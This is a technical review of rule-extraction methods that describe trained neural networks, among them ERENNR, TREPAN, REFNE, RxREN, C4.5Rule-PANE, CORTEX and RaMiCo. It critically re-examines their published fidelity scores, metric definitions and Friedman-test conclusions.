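Chakraborty and colleagues built an algorithm called ERENNR on RxREN's pruning. It prunes the inputs and then retrains the network so that each hidden unit outputs almost exactly +1 or −1. For each of these two outputs, it records the range of every input. It then lists the patterns of hidden outputs that occur in each class and turns each pattern into a rule about the inputs. Because it examines hidden units, ERENNR is eclectic and cannot be used on other kinds of model. Its ranges also describe the retrained network, which may differ from the one the user wanted to understand.

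ERENNR's way of merging ranges is hard to justify. If one hidden unit outputs +1 only for ages 20–60 and another outputs −1 only for ages 50–80, every example with both outputs has an age between 50 and 60. ERENNR instead uses the lowest and highest limits, which gives 20–80. Ranges this wide make many rules indistinguishable. On the Australian credit data, ERENNR reduced 124 patterns to two rules, which classified only 326 of 425 training examples correctly.

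Recursion then makes up for much of this. If a rule covers more than 5% of the examples and is wrong about more than 5% of those it covers, the program repeats the extraction on the covered examples, using inputs not yet in the rule. The result is a nested list, such as "if a, then check b". Nested rules can express interactions because each branch can have different conditions. In the example network, either b or c is enough when a is yes, but both are necessary when a is no.

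With both thresholds at 5%, the rules for Australian credit reached 86.0% accuracy on test data. With both at 10%, there were only three rules, and accuracy fell to 76.8%. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the thresholds that performed best in such trials, so the higher figure is probably a little optimistic.

In ten-fold cross-validation, ERENNR was more accurate than RxREN on all 11 datasets and more faithful on eight. Its lead in accuracy ranged from 0.1 points on blood donors to almost 12 on Australian credit. In a test on 230 women from the Pima data, ERENNR classified 79.1% of them correctly and RxREN 71.3%, but ERENNR's rules found only 35 of the 81 diabetics, while RxREN's found 62. A doctor screening for diabetes might well prefer RxREN's rules, despite the extra false alarms.

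For the census data, ERENNR's printed rules predict an income above $50,000 for people with a capital gain of $99,999, the highest value in the dataset, or with both a capital gain and a capital loss. The rules identify about 2% of the high earners. Their accuracy is 76.7%, but predicting a low income for everyone would score about 76%. The network's accuracy was only 78.0%, and the rules agreed with it on 96.3% of people, so they may be a fair description of a network that had learned very little.

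On a dataset of heart-attack patients, where the task was to predict whether a patient would survive for a year, the rules were right about all 18 test cases, one more than the network. The rules use only two columns, the number of months the patient survived and whether the patient was still alive. The dataset's creators derived the answer from those same columns, so the perfect score is meaningless, but anyone who reads the rules can see why. One rule for the Pima data requires blood pressure to be above zero, which excludes missing measurements because the dataset records them as zero.

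RE-Re-RX, from the same research group, is recursive and divides the work in a similar way to CTRENN. It builds a decision tree on the categorical inputs and adds ranges for the numeric inputs wherever the tree makes too many mistakes.

### Ensemble successors

RENNE, from 2024, applies RxNCM to an ensemble. It generates rules from the examples that the ensemble classifies correctly, and in tests on seven datasets it did better than RxNCM with a single network. A more accurate ensemble supplies more correctly classified examples, but RENNE still derives the ranges one input at a time.

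Another ensemble method, RE-E-NNS, extracts rules with decision trees rather than ranges, then merges them. It was more accurate than ERENNR on 10 of 12 datasets, with the largest gain on German credit, from 72.9% to 79.2%. On Australian credit, its accuracy was one point higher, but its rule sets had 11.9 conditions on average, compared with 2.4 for ERENNR. On the Pima data, its accuracy was 2.3 points higher but its fidelity was 8.4 points lower.

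## The 2021 comparison on fifteen datasets

Vilone and Longo ran all four algorithms and a fifth method, RxNCM, on the same 15 networks. This allows a better comparison than scores from separate papers, because each research group trains its own networks. C4.5Rule-PANE appears in their tables as C4.5-PANE. Later papers reuse their methods and metrics.

A year earlier, Vilone, Rizzo and Longo (2020) had scored four extractors on six metrics in *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence* and concluded that the metrics help to identify superior methods. In 2021, Vilone and Longo compared five extractors on eight metrics and concluded from a statistical test that no method was superior, although the scores themselves differ enormously.

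### Methods, datasets and networks

Vilone and Longo set three conditions for including a method. It must not use the model's weights or structure, it must give a global explanation, and its output must be if-then rules or something that can be converted into them, such as TREPAN's trees. They write that five methods meet these conditions. Their literature survey also describes G-REX, which evolves if-then rules with a genetic algorithm and seems to meet the conditions too, so the five are better seen as a selection than a complete list.

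The 15 datasets come from the UCI repository and are far larger than those in the original papers. They have between 12,330 and 581,012 rows, 3 to 54 input features and 2 to 26 classes, and eight have just two classes. Vilone and Longo removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair before training. This probably helped TREPAN, REFNE and C4.5Rule-PANE, which draw each feature separately when they generate inputs. Vilone and Longo also used SMOTE to add artificial examples of the rarer classes to the training data.

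Every network had two hidden layers of equal size, each with 2 to 256 units. Vilone and Longo searched for the settings that gave the best accuracy. They trained each network five times on different parts of the data and kept the version that did best on validation data, which was held back from training.

Some of the networks were still poor. The chess network, which predicts how many moves White needs to win an endgame, classified 77.1% of its training examples correctly but only 34.4% of the validation examples. Validation accuracy was 43.9% for recognising physical activities from body sensors, 56.7% for forest cover and 55.3% for telling from brain recordings (EEG) whether a person's eyes are open. Always giving the more common answer on the EEG data would score 55.1%. The published table of accuracies has only 10 networks above 70% on validation data and 11 on training data, not the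 12 that Vilone and Longo mention.

Rules can describe an inaccurate network faithfully, but the chess network is harder to describe. Its accuracy falls by 43 points on new positions, which suggests that it has memorised much of its training data, so there may be no compact pattern for rules to capture.

### The eight metrics

In these formulas, N is the number of inputs and R the number of rules.

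| Metric | Formula | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | inputs that at least one rule covers / N | higher |
| Correctness | inputs that the rules classify correctly / N | higher |
| Fidelity | inputs on which the rules and the network agree / N | higher |
| Robustness | Σ (f(xₙ) − f(xₙ + δ)) / N | higher |
| Number of rules | R | lower |
| Average rule length | (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R | lower |
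| Fraction of classes | classes that at least one rule predicts / all classes | higher |
| Fraction overlap | 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ overlap(rᵢ, rⱼ)/N | lower |

Here aᵢ is the number of antecedents in rule i, δ is a small amount of random noise, f(x) is the prediction for input x, and overlap(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the number of inputs that satisfy both rules. The last sum runs over all pairs of rules.

On the example network, the six paths of C4.5's tree and REFNE's six rules both have 100% completeness and fidelity, but they differ in rule length and overlap. The tree paths have 2.67 antecedents on average and never overlap, because an input can follow only one path. REFNE's rules have two antecedents each. Six of their 15 pairs each share one of the eight inputs, so the fraction overlap is (6 × 1/8)/15, or 5%.

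Correctness and fidelity both count an uncovered input as a failure, which greatly lowers REFNE's scores. On the bank marketing data, REFNE's rules covered only 1.02% of customers and had a fidelity of 1.02%, so they agreed with the network on practically every customer they covered. The network predicted that about 93% of customers would refuse the bank's offer, so adding "otherwise no" to REFNE's rules would have raised their fidelity from 1% to at least 93%. REFNE was also over 98% faithful on the inputs it covered in the pulsar, room occupancy, space shuttle and skin datasets.

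The robustness formula can't be quite right as printed. If noise changed none of the predictions, every difference, and so the score, would be zero, yet Vilone and Longo treat 1 as the best result. They presumably measured the share of predictions that stay the same. Six of the scores for RxREN and RxNCM lie between 49.8% and 50.7%, possibly because a rule's range starts at the lowest value in the data, such as a capital gain of zero, which most people in the census data have. Random noise would push about half of those people below zero and out of the range. The score would then depend on where the range starts and be a poor measure of the rule's quality.

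The overlap formula divides by zero when there is only one rule. The study records the overlap as 0 in these cases, which is the best possible score.

Some of the scores for fraction of classes are wrong. On the EEG data, RxREN's single rule covers 99.97% of the recordings and classifies 55.1% of them correctly, so one class makes up about 55.1% of the data and the other about 44.9%. TREPAN's tree covers every recording and, according to its fraction-of-classes score, predicts only one class, so its correctness should match one of those shares. Its correctness is 60.1%, which is possible only if the tree predicts both classes.

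Correctness isn't always consistent with the networks' accuracy either. The skin network, which recognises pixels that show human skin, misclassified 1.8% of validation examples, and C4.5Rule-PANE disagreed with it on 0.4% of inputs. The rules' error should be at most 2.2%, but the published figure is 9.8%, so the accuracy and the scores must come from different inputs.

### Fidelity and the size of the rule sets

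C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets. The table gives the results for eight of them, along with the averages over all 15.

| Dataset | C4.5Rule-PANE fidelity | TREPAN fidelity | RxREN fidelity | REFNE fidelity | REFNE completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 97.9% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 47.7% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | 98.5% | 97.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Credit card default | 94.2% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 81.9% | 94.4% |
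| Pulsars | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Skin | 99.6% | 85.4% | 69.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Chess | 32.9% | 23.1% | 22.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Letter recognition | 79.8% | 14.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Forest cover | 77.0% | 44.8% | 5.2% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Average of all 15 | 86.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

RxNCM averaged 41.0%. C4.5Rule-PANE and TREPAN covered every input on every dataset, and RxREN never covered less than 98%.

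The next table gives the number of rules, with the average number of antecedents per rule in brackets.

| Dataset | C4.5Rule-PANE | TREPAN | RxREN | REFNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,152 (16.5) | 9 (4.6) | 4 (1.0) | 822 (2.0) |
| Bank marketing | 1,079 (12.1) | 2 (1.0) | 2 (1.0) | 9 (1.0) |
| Credit card default | 2,885 (14.6) | 3 (12.3) | 1 (1.0) | 8,467 (1.6) |
| Pulsars | 550 (9.9) | 2 (2.0) | 2 (1.0) | 1,382 (1.0) |
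| Skin | 460 (9.5) | 2 (2.0) | 1 (1.0) | 53,695 (2.0) |
| Chess | 24,769 (16.1) | 9 (17.8) | 1 (1.0) | 0 |
| Letter recognition | 13,826 (15.2) | 4 (13.0) | 1 (1.0) | 538 (3.0) |
| Forest cover | 150,534 (20.9) | 9 (3.8) | 18 (1.0) | 103,187 (2.0) |

C4.5Rule-PANE's smallest rule set, for room occupancy, had 397 rules. A set of 150,534 rules with 21 conditions each is too large for anyone to read. The chess dataset has 28,056 positions and there were almost as many rules, but their predictions still differed from the network's two-thirds of the time.

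Vilone and Longo write that C4.5Rule-PANE produced the biggest rule sets on all 15 datasets. By number of rules, this is true of only eight datasets. REFNE produced more rules on the other seven, including over 100 times as many on the skin data.

TREPAN needed between two and nine rules. Its average fidelity was 17 points lower than C4.5Rule-PANE's, but nearly all of that gap came from datasets with more than two classes.

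| Average fidelity | C4.5Rule-PANE | TREPAN | RxREN | REFNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets with two classes | 96.1% | 90.5% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| Seven datasets with more classes | 76.0% | 46.2% | 25.3% | 13.6% |

A tree with four leaves can predict at most four of the 26 letters, so TREPAN could not describe the network trained on the letter dataset. On datasets with two classes, its fidelity was on average within six points of C4.5Rule-PANE's, with a tiny fraction of the rules. Fidelity has to be compared with what a trivial rule would score, so this result may be less favorable than it looks.

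### Rule sets that give one answer

The task on the credit card data is to predict which clients in Taiwan will fail to repay their debts. RxREN produced one rule with one condition. The rule covered every client, so it gave them all the same class. Its correctness of 77.87% is the share of clients in that class, which must be the clients who repay. Its fidelity of 92.5% is the share of clients for whom the network also predicts that class.

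TREPAN's tree has the same correctness and fidelity to four decimal places. It has three rules with about 12 antecedents each, and at least one of them supposedly predicts default. For the scores to match so closely, that rule must either apply to almost nobody, which is much more likely, or have effects on both measures that cancel out exactly. RxNCM also has one rule and a fidelity of 92.5%.

C4.5Rule-PANE's 2,885 rules improve on this by only 1.7 points. Their predictions differ from the network's for 5.8% of clients, while the network predicts default for 7.5%. If all the differences concern clients predicted to default by the network, the rules miss more than three quarters of these clients, the ones for whom someone would want an explanation. The network classified 74.7% of validation examples correctly, a lower share than if it had predicted that everyone would repay.

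RxREN also predicted just one class on almost every dataset. On eight datasets it produced a single rule, which can predict only one class. On five more it produced several rules that together covered every input and, judging by the fraction of classes, all predicted the same class. The correctness scores are consistent with this. In Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions, the first player loses 24.62% of the positions, and RxREN's correctness is also 24.62%. REFNE's is 9.55%, the share of positions that end in a draw. The first player wins about two thirds of the positions, so both methods were wrong most of the time.

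On the bank data, RxREN predicted that every customer would accept the offer. This was correct for 11.2% of them, while predicting that every customer would decline would have been correct for 88.8%. RxREN's average fidelity of 46.4% therefore mostly measures how often each network predicts one particular class.

These constant answers are a useful point of comparison for the other methods. The middle column of the next table shows the fidelity of always giving the class that the network predicts more often, calculated from RxREN's scores.

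| Dataset | Always the commoner class | TREPAN | C4.5Rule-PANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 69.7% | 90.0% | 97.9% |
| Online shoppers | 80.0% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| Skin | about 70% | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| Bank marketing | 93.1% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| EEG | 66.3% | 68.6% | 81.9% |
| Credit card default | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.2% |

TREPAN described much of the network's behaviour on the first three datasets, some on the bank data, and almost none on the last two. Of its trees for the skin data and credit card default, only the skin tree explains any of the network's behaviour, although its fidelity is lower (85.4% against 92.5%).

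### Why the test found no best method

Vilone and Longo looked for an overall winner with the Friedman test, which asks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. For each dataset, they ranked the five methods on each of the eight metrics, with 1 for the best and an average rank for ties, and added up the ranks. If k methods are ranked n times and method j has the total Rⱼ, the test statistic is

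Q = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − n(k + 1)/2)²

The term n(k + 1)/2 is the total each method would have if all were equally good. Software usually raises Q slightly to allow for ties. With five methods, a Q above about 9.49 is significant at the 5% level.

The published scores for the chess data give these ranks.

| Metric | C4.5Rule-PANE | TREPAN | RxREN | REFNE | RxNCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
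| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fidelity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Number of rules | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average rule length | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fraction of classes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fraction overlap | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 18.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 25.5 | 28.5 |

If the methods performed equally, each would have a total of 24. The formula gives 2.8, or 3.09 after correcting for ties. Vilone and Longo report the corrected value, which is far from significant.

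REFNE found no rules for this network. An empty rule set gets the best scores for number of rules and rule length, and noise can't change its predictions because it makes none. REFNE therefore came first on three metrics, tied for first on a fourth, and finished ahead of RxNCM, which did produce rules.

In the test, a poor rank on one metric can also cancel a good rank on another. C4.5Rule-PANE is the most faithful method and produces one of the two largest rule sets on every dataset, so its good and bad ranks offset each other. With only eight rankings per dataset, a method would have to do well on nearly all of them to stand out.

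Only the credit card default dataset gave a significant result (statistic 10.48, p = 0.033). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 separate tests at the 5% level. Vilone and Longo identify REFNE as the worst method on this dataset and attribute this to the dataset's lack of categorical features, although their table lists three. TREPAN and RxREN had the best totals, with rules that predict the same class for almost every client.

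Vilone and Longo then applied the test to all the datasets together. They report a Q statistic of −1414 and a p-value of 1, and take this as further evidence that no method is better than the rest. But Q is a sum of squares multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The standard calculation returns a p-value of 1 for any negative statistic. The result must come from a mistake and is not evidence about the methods.

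Done correctly on the published scores, the test uses 120 rankings, one for each of eight metrics on each of 15 datasets, and gives a statistic of about 41, or 47 after correcting for ties. Both are far above the threshold of 9.49, though the p-value would be too low because the rankings aren't independent. For instance, fidelity and correctness tend to rise together. A more cautious version ranks the methods once per dataset, by their totals on that dataset, and gives a statistic of about 33, which is still far above the threshold.

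| Average rank | C4.5Rule-PANE | TREPAN | RxREN | RxNCM | REFNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight metrics | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.32 | 3.64 |
| Fidelity only | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.53 | 3.93 | 4.20 |
| Number of rules only | 4.53 | 2.60 | 1.70 | 2.03 | 4.13 |

So the methods differ, mainly because REFNE and RxNCM rank low. Vilone and Longo are still right that there is no overall winner, since C4.5Rule-PANE and TREPAN rank almost equally. On fidelity alone, the test statistic is about 42 and there is a clear winner.

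An average over all eight metrics isn't a sensible basis for choosing a method. It gives overlap the same weight as fidelity, and it ignores the size of the differences between methods. For example, TREPAN ranks second to C4.5Rule-PANE in fidelity on both the pulsar and letter recognition data, though it trails by half a point on the first and by 65 points on the second.

Vilone and Longo also checked whether small rule sets score worse on the other metrics, as the results seemed to suggest. Rank correlations showed that the number and length of the rules were moderately correlated with all the other metrics, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.66. They rejected a trade-off because they counted only coefficients above 0.66 as strong. That threshold seems too strict. With 75 rule sets, even a coefficient of 0.33 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and larger rule sets did tend to be more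 faithful. The correlations are too weak to predict how any single rule set will score, but they are more consistent with a trade-off than with the lack of one.

### How the tested versions differ from the originals

The scores are for the programs that Vilone and Longo ran, which differ from the published algorithms in several ways. The most general change affects C4.5Rule-PANE, which Zhou and Jiang designed for ensembles, and REFNE, which Zhou and colleagues also designed for ensembles. Vilone and Longo applied each to a single network. This shouldn't prevent the rules from matching the network, but it removes the gain in accuracy from voting.

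It also seems that C4.5Rule-PANE was run without the step that shortens the rules. The skin data has three features, the red, green and blue values of a pixel. A simplified rule would need at most six conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each feature, but the rules average 9.5. Many of the conditions must therefore be redundant, such as "red above 50" in a rule that already requires red to be above 70. Unsimplified tree paths contain such conditions because a tree often tests the same feature several times on the way down.

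The rule lengths on the other datasets fit this explanation. In a binary tree with L leaves, the average path to a leaf has at least log₂ L conditions. For the 397 rules on room occupancy, that minimum is 8.6 and the average is 9.5. For the 150,534 rules on forest cover, the minimum is 17.2 and the average is 20.9. The average exceeds the minimum for all 15 rule sets.

The lack of overlap between the rules supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the metric averages over all pairs of rules, and 397 rules make 78,606 pairs. Even if every input satisfied three rules at once, the score would be 0.00004, which rounds to zero at the four decimal places in the published table.

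Simplified rules would have been shorter and probably fewer. On the example network, the same step turned six paths into three rules and a default. Simplification might also have lowered C4.5Rule-PANE's fidelity, because it drops exceptions in the relabelled data.

Part of the size also comes from a lack of tuning. Vilone and Longo did not adjust the methods' settings, so as not to favour one metric over another. In a 2022 follow-up, *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, they tuned a decision tree that imitates a network, by trying different limits on its depth and on the number of examples at each leaf. For credit card default, the tuned tree had 686 leaves and a fidelity of 99%, compared with 2,885 rules and 94% in 2021. For online shoppers, it had 52 leaves and a fidelity that rounded to 100%, compared with 1,346 rules and 98%. On the census data, however, the tuned tree was larger, with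 4,064 leaves compared with 1,152 in 2021. These figures are only roughly comparable because the networks were different. The follow-up calls its tree program C4.5, but the program's options for choosing tests included criteria such as entropy and the Gini index, and not C4.5's default, the gain ratio.

Vilone and Longo ran REFNE with the faster substitute for ChiMerge. They set its fidelity threshold to 50% because this let it produce rules on 14 of the 15 datasets. A rule that only just meets this threshold agrees with a two-class network no more often than random guessing would.

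The threshold doesn't seem to have worked as intended either. On Connect-4, REFNE produced three rules that all predict the same class and together cover every position, so at least one rule must cover a third or more of the positions. If that rule agreed with the network on half of them, the fidelity of the whole set would be at least a sixth (16.7%), but it was 2.3%. The program must have checked the rules on different inputs from those used for the final scores, perhaps the randomly generated ones. Random Connect-4 boards would mostly be impossible positions, with pieces floating above empty squares.

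The 2021 version of RxREN is the hardest to recognise. All of its rules, and all of RxNCM's, have a single condition on all 15 datasets. In the 2024 tests of CTRENN, both algorithms produced two rules with two to five conditions. Two of the datasets appear in both studies, so the difference in accuracy is easy to see.

| Dataset and algorithm | 2024 tests of CTRENN | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|
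| Bank marketing, RxREN | 84.3% | 11.2% |
| Bank marketing, RxNCM | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Census income, RxREN | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| Census income, RxNCM | 81.5% | 24.4% |

Different networks could explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 73. A missing default rule may be part of the reason. The original RxREN ends with a default rule, whereas most of the rule sets in this study predict only one class. A new method that beats RxREN's scores from this study may therefore have beaten little more than a classifier that always predicts the same class.

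TREPAN's implementation is the closest to the original algorithm. It combined the gain ratio from Craven and Shavlik's conference paper with the wider search for m-of-n tests from Craven's thesis, and Vilone and Longo limited the size of the trees to 15 to save computing time. Craven and Shavlik had also used a limit of 15, but theirs counted only internal nodes, which allows up to 16 leaves. No tree in the 2021 study has more than nine leaves and six have exactly nine, so the limit was probably stricter and seems to have stopped those six early. Four of those six trees describe networks with between 3 and 18 classes. A higher limit would have taken more computing time and produced larger trees, but TREPAN's low fidelity on those datasets may be due as much to the limit as to the algorithm.

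## CORTEX and other newer methods tested against the four

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) tested a new extractor, CORTEX (Cost-Sensitive Rule and Tree Extraction), against TREPAN, C4.5Rule-PANE, REFNE and RxREN, using Giulia Vilone's published code for all four. CORTEX relabels data with the classes the network predicts, grows a decision tree and turns each path into a rule. It aims to avoid the huge rule sets that other extractors produce and to cope with data in which some classes are rare.

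### How CORTEX weighs mistakes

An ordinary tree gives each leaf the class of most of its examples. CORTEX gives it the class with the lowest total cost of mistakes. By default, putting an example of class i into class j costs

cost(i, j) = (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)/Nᵢ

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. Correct answers cost nothing.

Suppose a network predicts "disease" for 100 of 1,000 patients and "healthy" for the rest. Changing a "disease" prediction to "healthy" costs 1,000/100 = 10, and the reverse costs 1,000/900 = 1.11. A leaf with three "disease" patients and 20 "healthy" ones would cost 3 × 10 = 30 if labelled "healthy" but only 20 × 1.11 = 22.2 if labelled "disease", so CORTEX labels it "disease". With two classes and the default costs, a leaf gets the rare class whenever that class is more common in the leaf than in the data as a whole.

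This is an odd choice for describing a network, because the leaf's label now differs from the network's for 20 of its 23 patients, whereas an ordinary tree's would differ for three. The tree learns from the network's labels, which contain no information about which of them are wrong, yet Kopanja and colleagues write that CORTEX can identify cases where a network wrongly assigns members of a rare class to the common one.

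Costs can also affect the choice of tests. In the example network the two outputs are equally common, so every mistake costs 2. Suppose the program picks the test that lowers the total cost most, as cost-sensitive trees commonly do. With no test, the cost is 4 × 2 = 8. A test on a leaves one mistake in each branch and lowers the cost to 4. If the program then tests b where a is yes, it separates the two inputs where both are yes, but the other two still have different outputs, so one mistake remains and the cost stays the same. A program that requires every test to lower the cost would therefore stop at "if a then yes, otherwise no", which has a fidelity of 75%, even though the second test lowers the entropy from 0.811 to 0.5 bits. Such early stopping may be one reason CORTEX's trees are small.

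### The tests against the four

Kopanja and colleagues used eight UCI datasets with 1,000 to 8,124 rows and 2 to 29 classes. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers and repeated everything on 100 random splits of the data. They scored the rules on six of the eight metrics from 2021, leaving out overlap and the fraction of classes. The table gives the average fidelity for networks with two hidden layers.

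| Dataset | C4.5Rule-PANE | CORTEX | TREPAN | RxREN | REFNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 86.6% | 84.1% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 25.2% |
| Contraceptive choice | 87.1% | 83.6% | 66.9% | 37.5% | 55.5% |
| German credit | 86.2% | 87.5% | 83.2% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Mushrooms | 100% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 48.5% | 0% |
| Page blocks | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.6% | 11.1% | 34.3% |
| Waveforms | 79.4% | 88.8% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 0.6% |
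| Wine | 93.7% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 46.9% | 55.4% |
| Yeast | 87.2% | 91.3% | 40.9% | 41.1% | 13.4% |
| Average | 89.8% | 89.9% | 72.7% | 40.9% | 31.2% |

CORTEX clearly beats TREPAN, RxREN and REFNE on fidelity and ties with C4.5Rule-PANE, which is ahead on five datasets and behind on three. The two also tie on correctness, with averages of 65.9% and 65.4%. CORTEX's main advantage over C4.5Rule-PANE is its smaller rule sets. It produced 10 to 53 rules per dataset, compared with 205 to 1,618, and its rules had fewer conditions.

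The study's sixth method was a plain decision tree from a standard software library, trained on the network's labels with extra weight for rare classes. It had 100% fidelity on every dataset, but on most of them it produced two to seven times as many rules as CORTEX. The plain tree and CORTEX each led in robustness on four datasets. By average rank, CORTEX came first only in completeness, where it tied with three other methods.

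A fidelity of exactly 100% in every run is a warning sign. Kopanja and colleagues trained each network on 70% of the data and built the extractors on the other 30%, and they seem to have scored the extractors on those same rows. A tree of unlimited size can memorise the network's answer for each row. The plain tree's correctness also equals the network's test accuracy to three decimal places on all eight datasets, which is what memorised answers would give. The scores therefore measure how well the rules fit the rows they came from, and fidelity on new inputs could be much lower. This probably inflates the scores of the largest rule sets most. On the abalone data, for example, C4.5Rule-PANE produced 1,618 rules from about 1,250 rows. CORTEX may therefore compare better with C4.5Rule-PANE than the table suggests.

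### Faults in the baseline results

Kopanja and colleagues report no tuning of the four baselines. CORTEX also ran with its default costs, so tuning gave it no unfair advantage, but only CORTEX and the plain tree adjusted for rare classes. The bigger problem is that some of the baseline results look wrong.

The clearest case is TREPAN's number of rules. The published averages lie between 1,505 and 1,530 on all eight datasets, with standard deviations of about 885, and rise slightly from each dataset to the next in alphabetical order. This pattern would appear if the program never reset its rule counter over the 100 runs. If the counter grew by about 30 rules per run, its average at the end of a run would be about 1,530 and its standard deviation about 880. The true number of rules for a dataset would then be the increase in the published average from the previous dataset.

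| Dataset | C4.5Rule-PANE | Plain tree | CORTEX | TREPAN, published | TREPAN, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1,618 | 157 | 42 | 1,505 | 6 |
| Contraceptive choice | 492 | 86 | 18 | 1,512 | 6 |
| German credit | 205 | 38 | 12 | 1,515 | 4 |
| Mushrooms | 1,575 | 16 | 10 | 1,517 | 2 |
| Page blocks | 694 | 34 | 18 | 1,520 | 3 |
| Waveforms | 1,434 | 175 | 53 | 1,524 | 4 |
| Wine | 805 | 144 | 22 | 1,527 | 3 |
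| Yeast | 494 | 66 | 37 | 1,530 | 3 |

The recalculated numbers are consistent with the two to nine rules that TREPAN produced in 2021. By this count, TREPAN would have fewer rules than CORTEX on every dataset, whereas Kopanja and colleagues rank it last on this measure. The same fault may well explain why they also rank it last for rule length, with an average of about 19 conditions on every dataset. If so, CORTEX has higher fidelity than TREPAN but produces more rules.

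RxREN's rules classified only 35.3% of the German credit applicants correctly. With only two classes, reversing every prediction would have given over 60%. On the same dataset, RxREN reached 67.4% in tests by Chakraborty and colleagues and 73.5% in the tests of CTRENN.

REFNE found no rules for the mushroom dataset. Yet every foul-smelling mushroom in that dataset is poisonous, and the network classified the test mushrooms perfectly, so REFNE should have found the rule "if the smell is foul, then poisonous" at the first step. It may have missed this rule because of how the data encode smell. Kopanja and colleagues gave each possible smell its own yes/no column. If REFNE draws the value of each column separately, it generates mushrooms with several smells at once, and a single unexpected classification by the network is enough for REFNE to reject the rule.

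Outperforming these versions of RxREN and REFNE is therefore weak evidence for CORTEX. The comparison with the plain tree is more informative, but the tree needs to be limited to CORTEX's size and scored on new data.

### The argumentation-based method

In 2022, Vilone and Longo had already tried another way to get smaller rule sets. Their method groups the rows by the class that the network predicts, then finds dense clusters within each group. Each cluster becomes a rule that lists the lowest and highest value of every feature in that cluster. Since these ranges often overlap, many inputs satisfy rules that give different classes.

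To settle such conflicts, the method borrows from argumentation theory, which studies how to draw a conclusion from arguments that contradict one another. It treats each rule as an argument. When rules A and B give different classes, the weight of A's attack on B is

weight = rows that satisfy both rules and that the network puts in A's class / rows that satisfy both rules

If 50 rows satisfy both rules and the network puts 30 in A's class and 20 in B's, A's attack on B has a weight of 0.6 and B's attack on A has a weight of 0.4. Vilone and Longo ignore attacks below 0.55, so only A's attack counts. For each new input, the program ranks the rules that apply, with those that have few or weak attackers highest, and assigns the class of the top rule.

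Their only baseline was a tuned C4.5 tree that imitated the same network. They ran none of the four as published.

| Dataset | Fidelity, arguments | Fidelity, tuned tree | Rules, arguments | Rules, tuned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 81% | 99% | 294 | 4,064 |
| Avila Bible copyists | 52% | 59% | 139 | 1,614 |
| Credit card default | 80% | 99% | 491 | 686 |
| Hotel bookings | 52% | 97% | 151 | 6,041 |
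| Online shoppers | 100% | 100% | 108 | 52 |

The new method produced fewer rules than the tree on four datasets. It matched the tree's fidelity only on the online shoppers dataset, where the tree had half as many rules. Vilone and Longo conclude that their rule sets are potentially easier to understand but still less faithful.

Even the first part of that conclusion is doubtful. On the hotel data, the overlap score is 0.99, so an average pair of rules both apply to 99% of the bookings. Because the conditions exclude almost nothing, the classification depends almost entirely on the ranking of attacks, and a reader with the 151 rules but not the ranking could classify hardly any bookings.

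The example network gives an extreme case. If the four "yes" inputs form one cluster and the four "no" inputs another, each feature takes both values in both clusters. Both rules then cover all eight inputs. Each attack has a weight of 4/8 = 0.5, which is too low to count, so the method leaves every input undecided.

The baseline's scores also contain a mistake. Vilone and Longo write that the tree had higher correctness on all five datasets, but their figures show higher correctness for the arguments on credit card default (65% against 60%) and on the Avila data (55% against 12%). The 12% can't be right, because the Avila network was 91% accurate on validation data, so a tree that agreed with it on 59% of comparable inputs must have been right on at least 50%.

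### RaMiCo and a fuzzy extractor

Researchers outside this group use different baselines. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) introduced RaMiCo, which extracts rules about what would change a model's answer. It pairs rows from different classes, copies one value at a time from one row to the other, and checks whether the model's answer changes. It then averages similar changes into a rule, such as "if age rises from about 30 to about 35, the class changes from 0 to 1".

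The RaMiCo paper compares RaMiCo with LORE, which explains single predictions, and with a "Trepan-inspired" method. The second method trains an ordinary decision tree on the model's answers and looks for small changes that move an input to another class. It doesn't use TREPAN's m-of-n tests, so its results are weak evidence of how TREPAN itself would perform.

Fidelity is also defined differently in their experiment, as the share of inputs for which the change in a rule produces the predicted class. For the example network, the rule that changing b from no to yes changes the prediction from no to yes applies to three inputs and works for two of them, so its fidelity is 67%. Over five datasets and two kinds of model, RaMiCo averaged 73.7%, the tree method 70.2% and LORE 61.3%. RaMiCo had higher fidelity than the tree method in six of the ten comparisons and lower fidelity in the other four,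 including both on a dataset of car evaluations, where the tree method was 11 points ahead. RaMiCo's rules were shorter because each changes only one feature.

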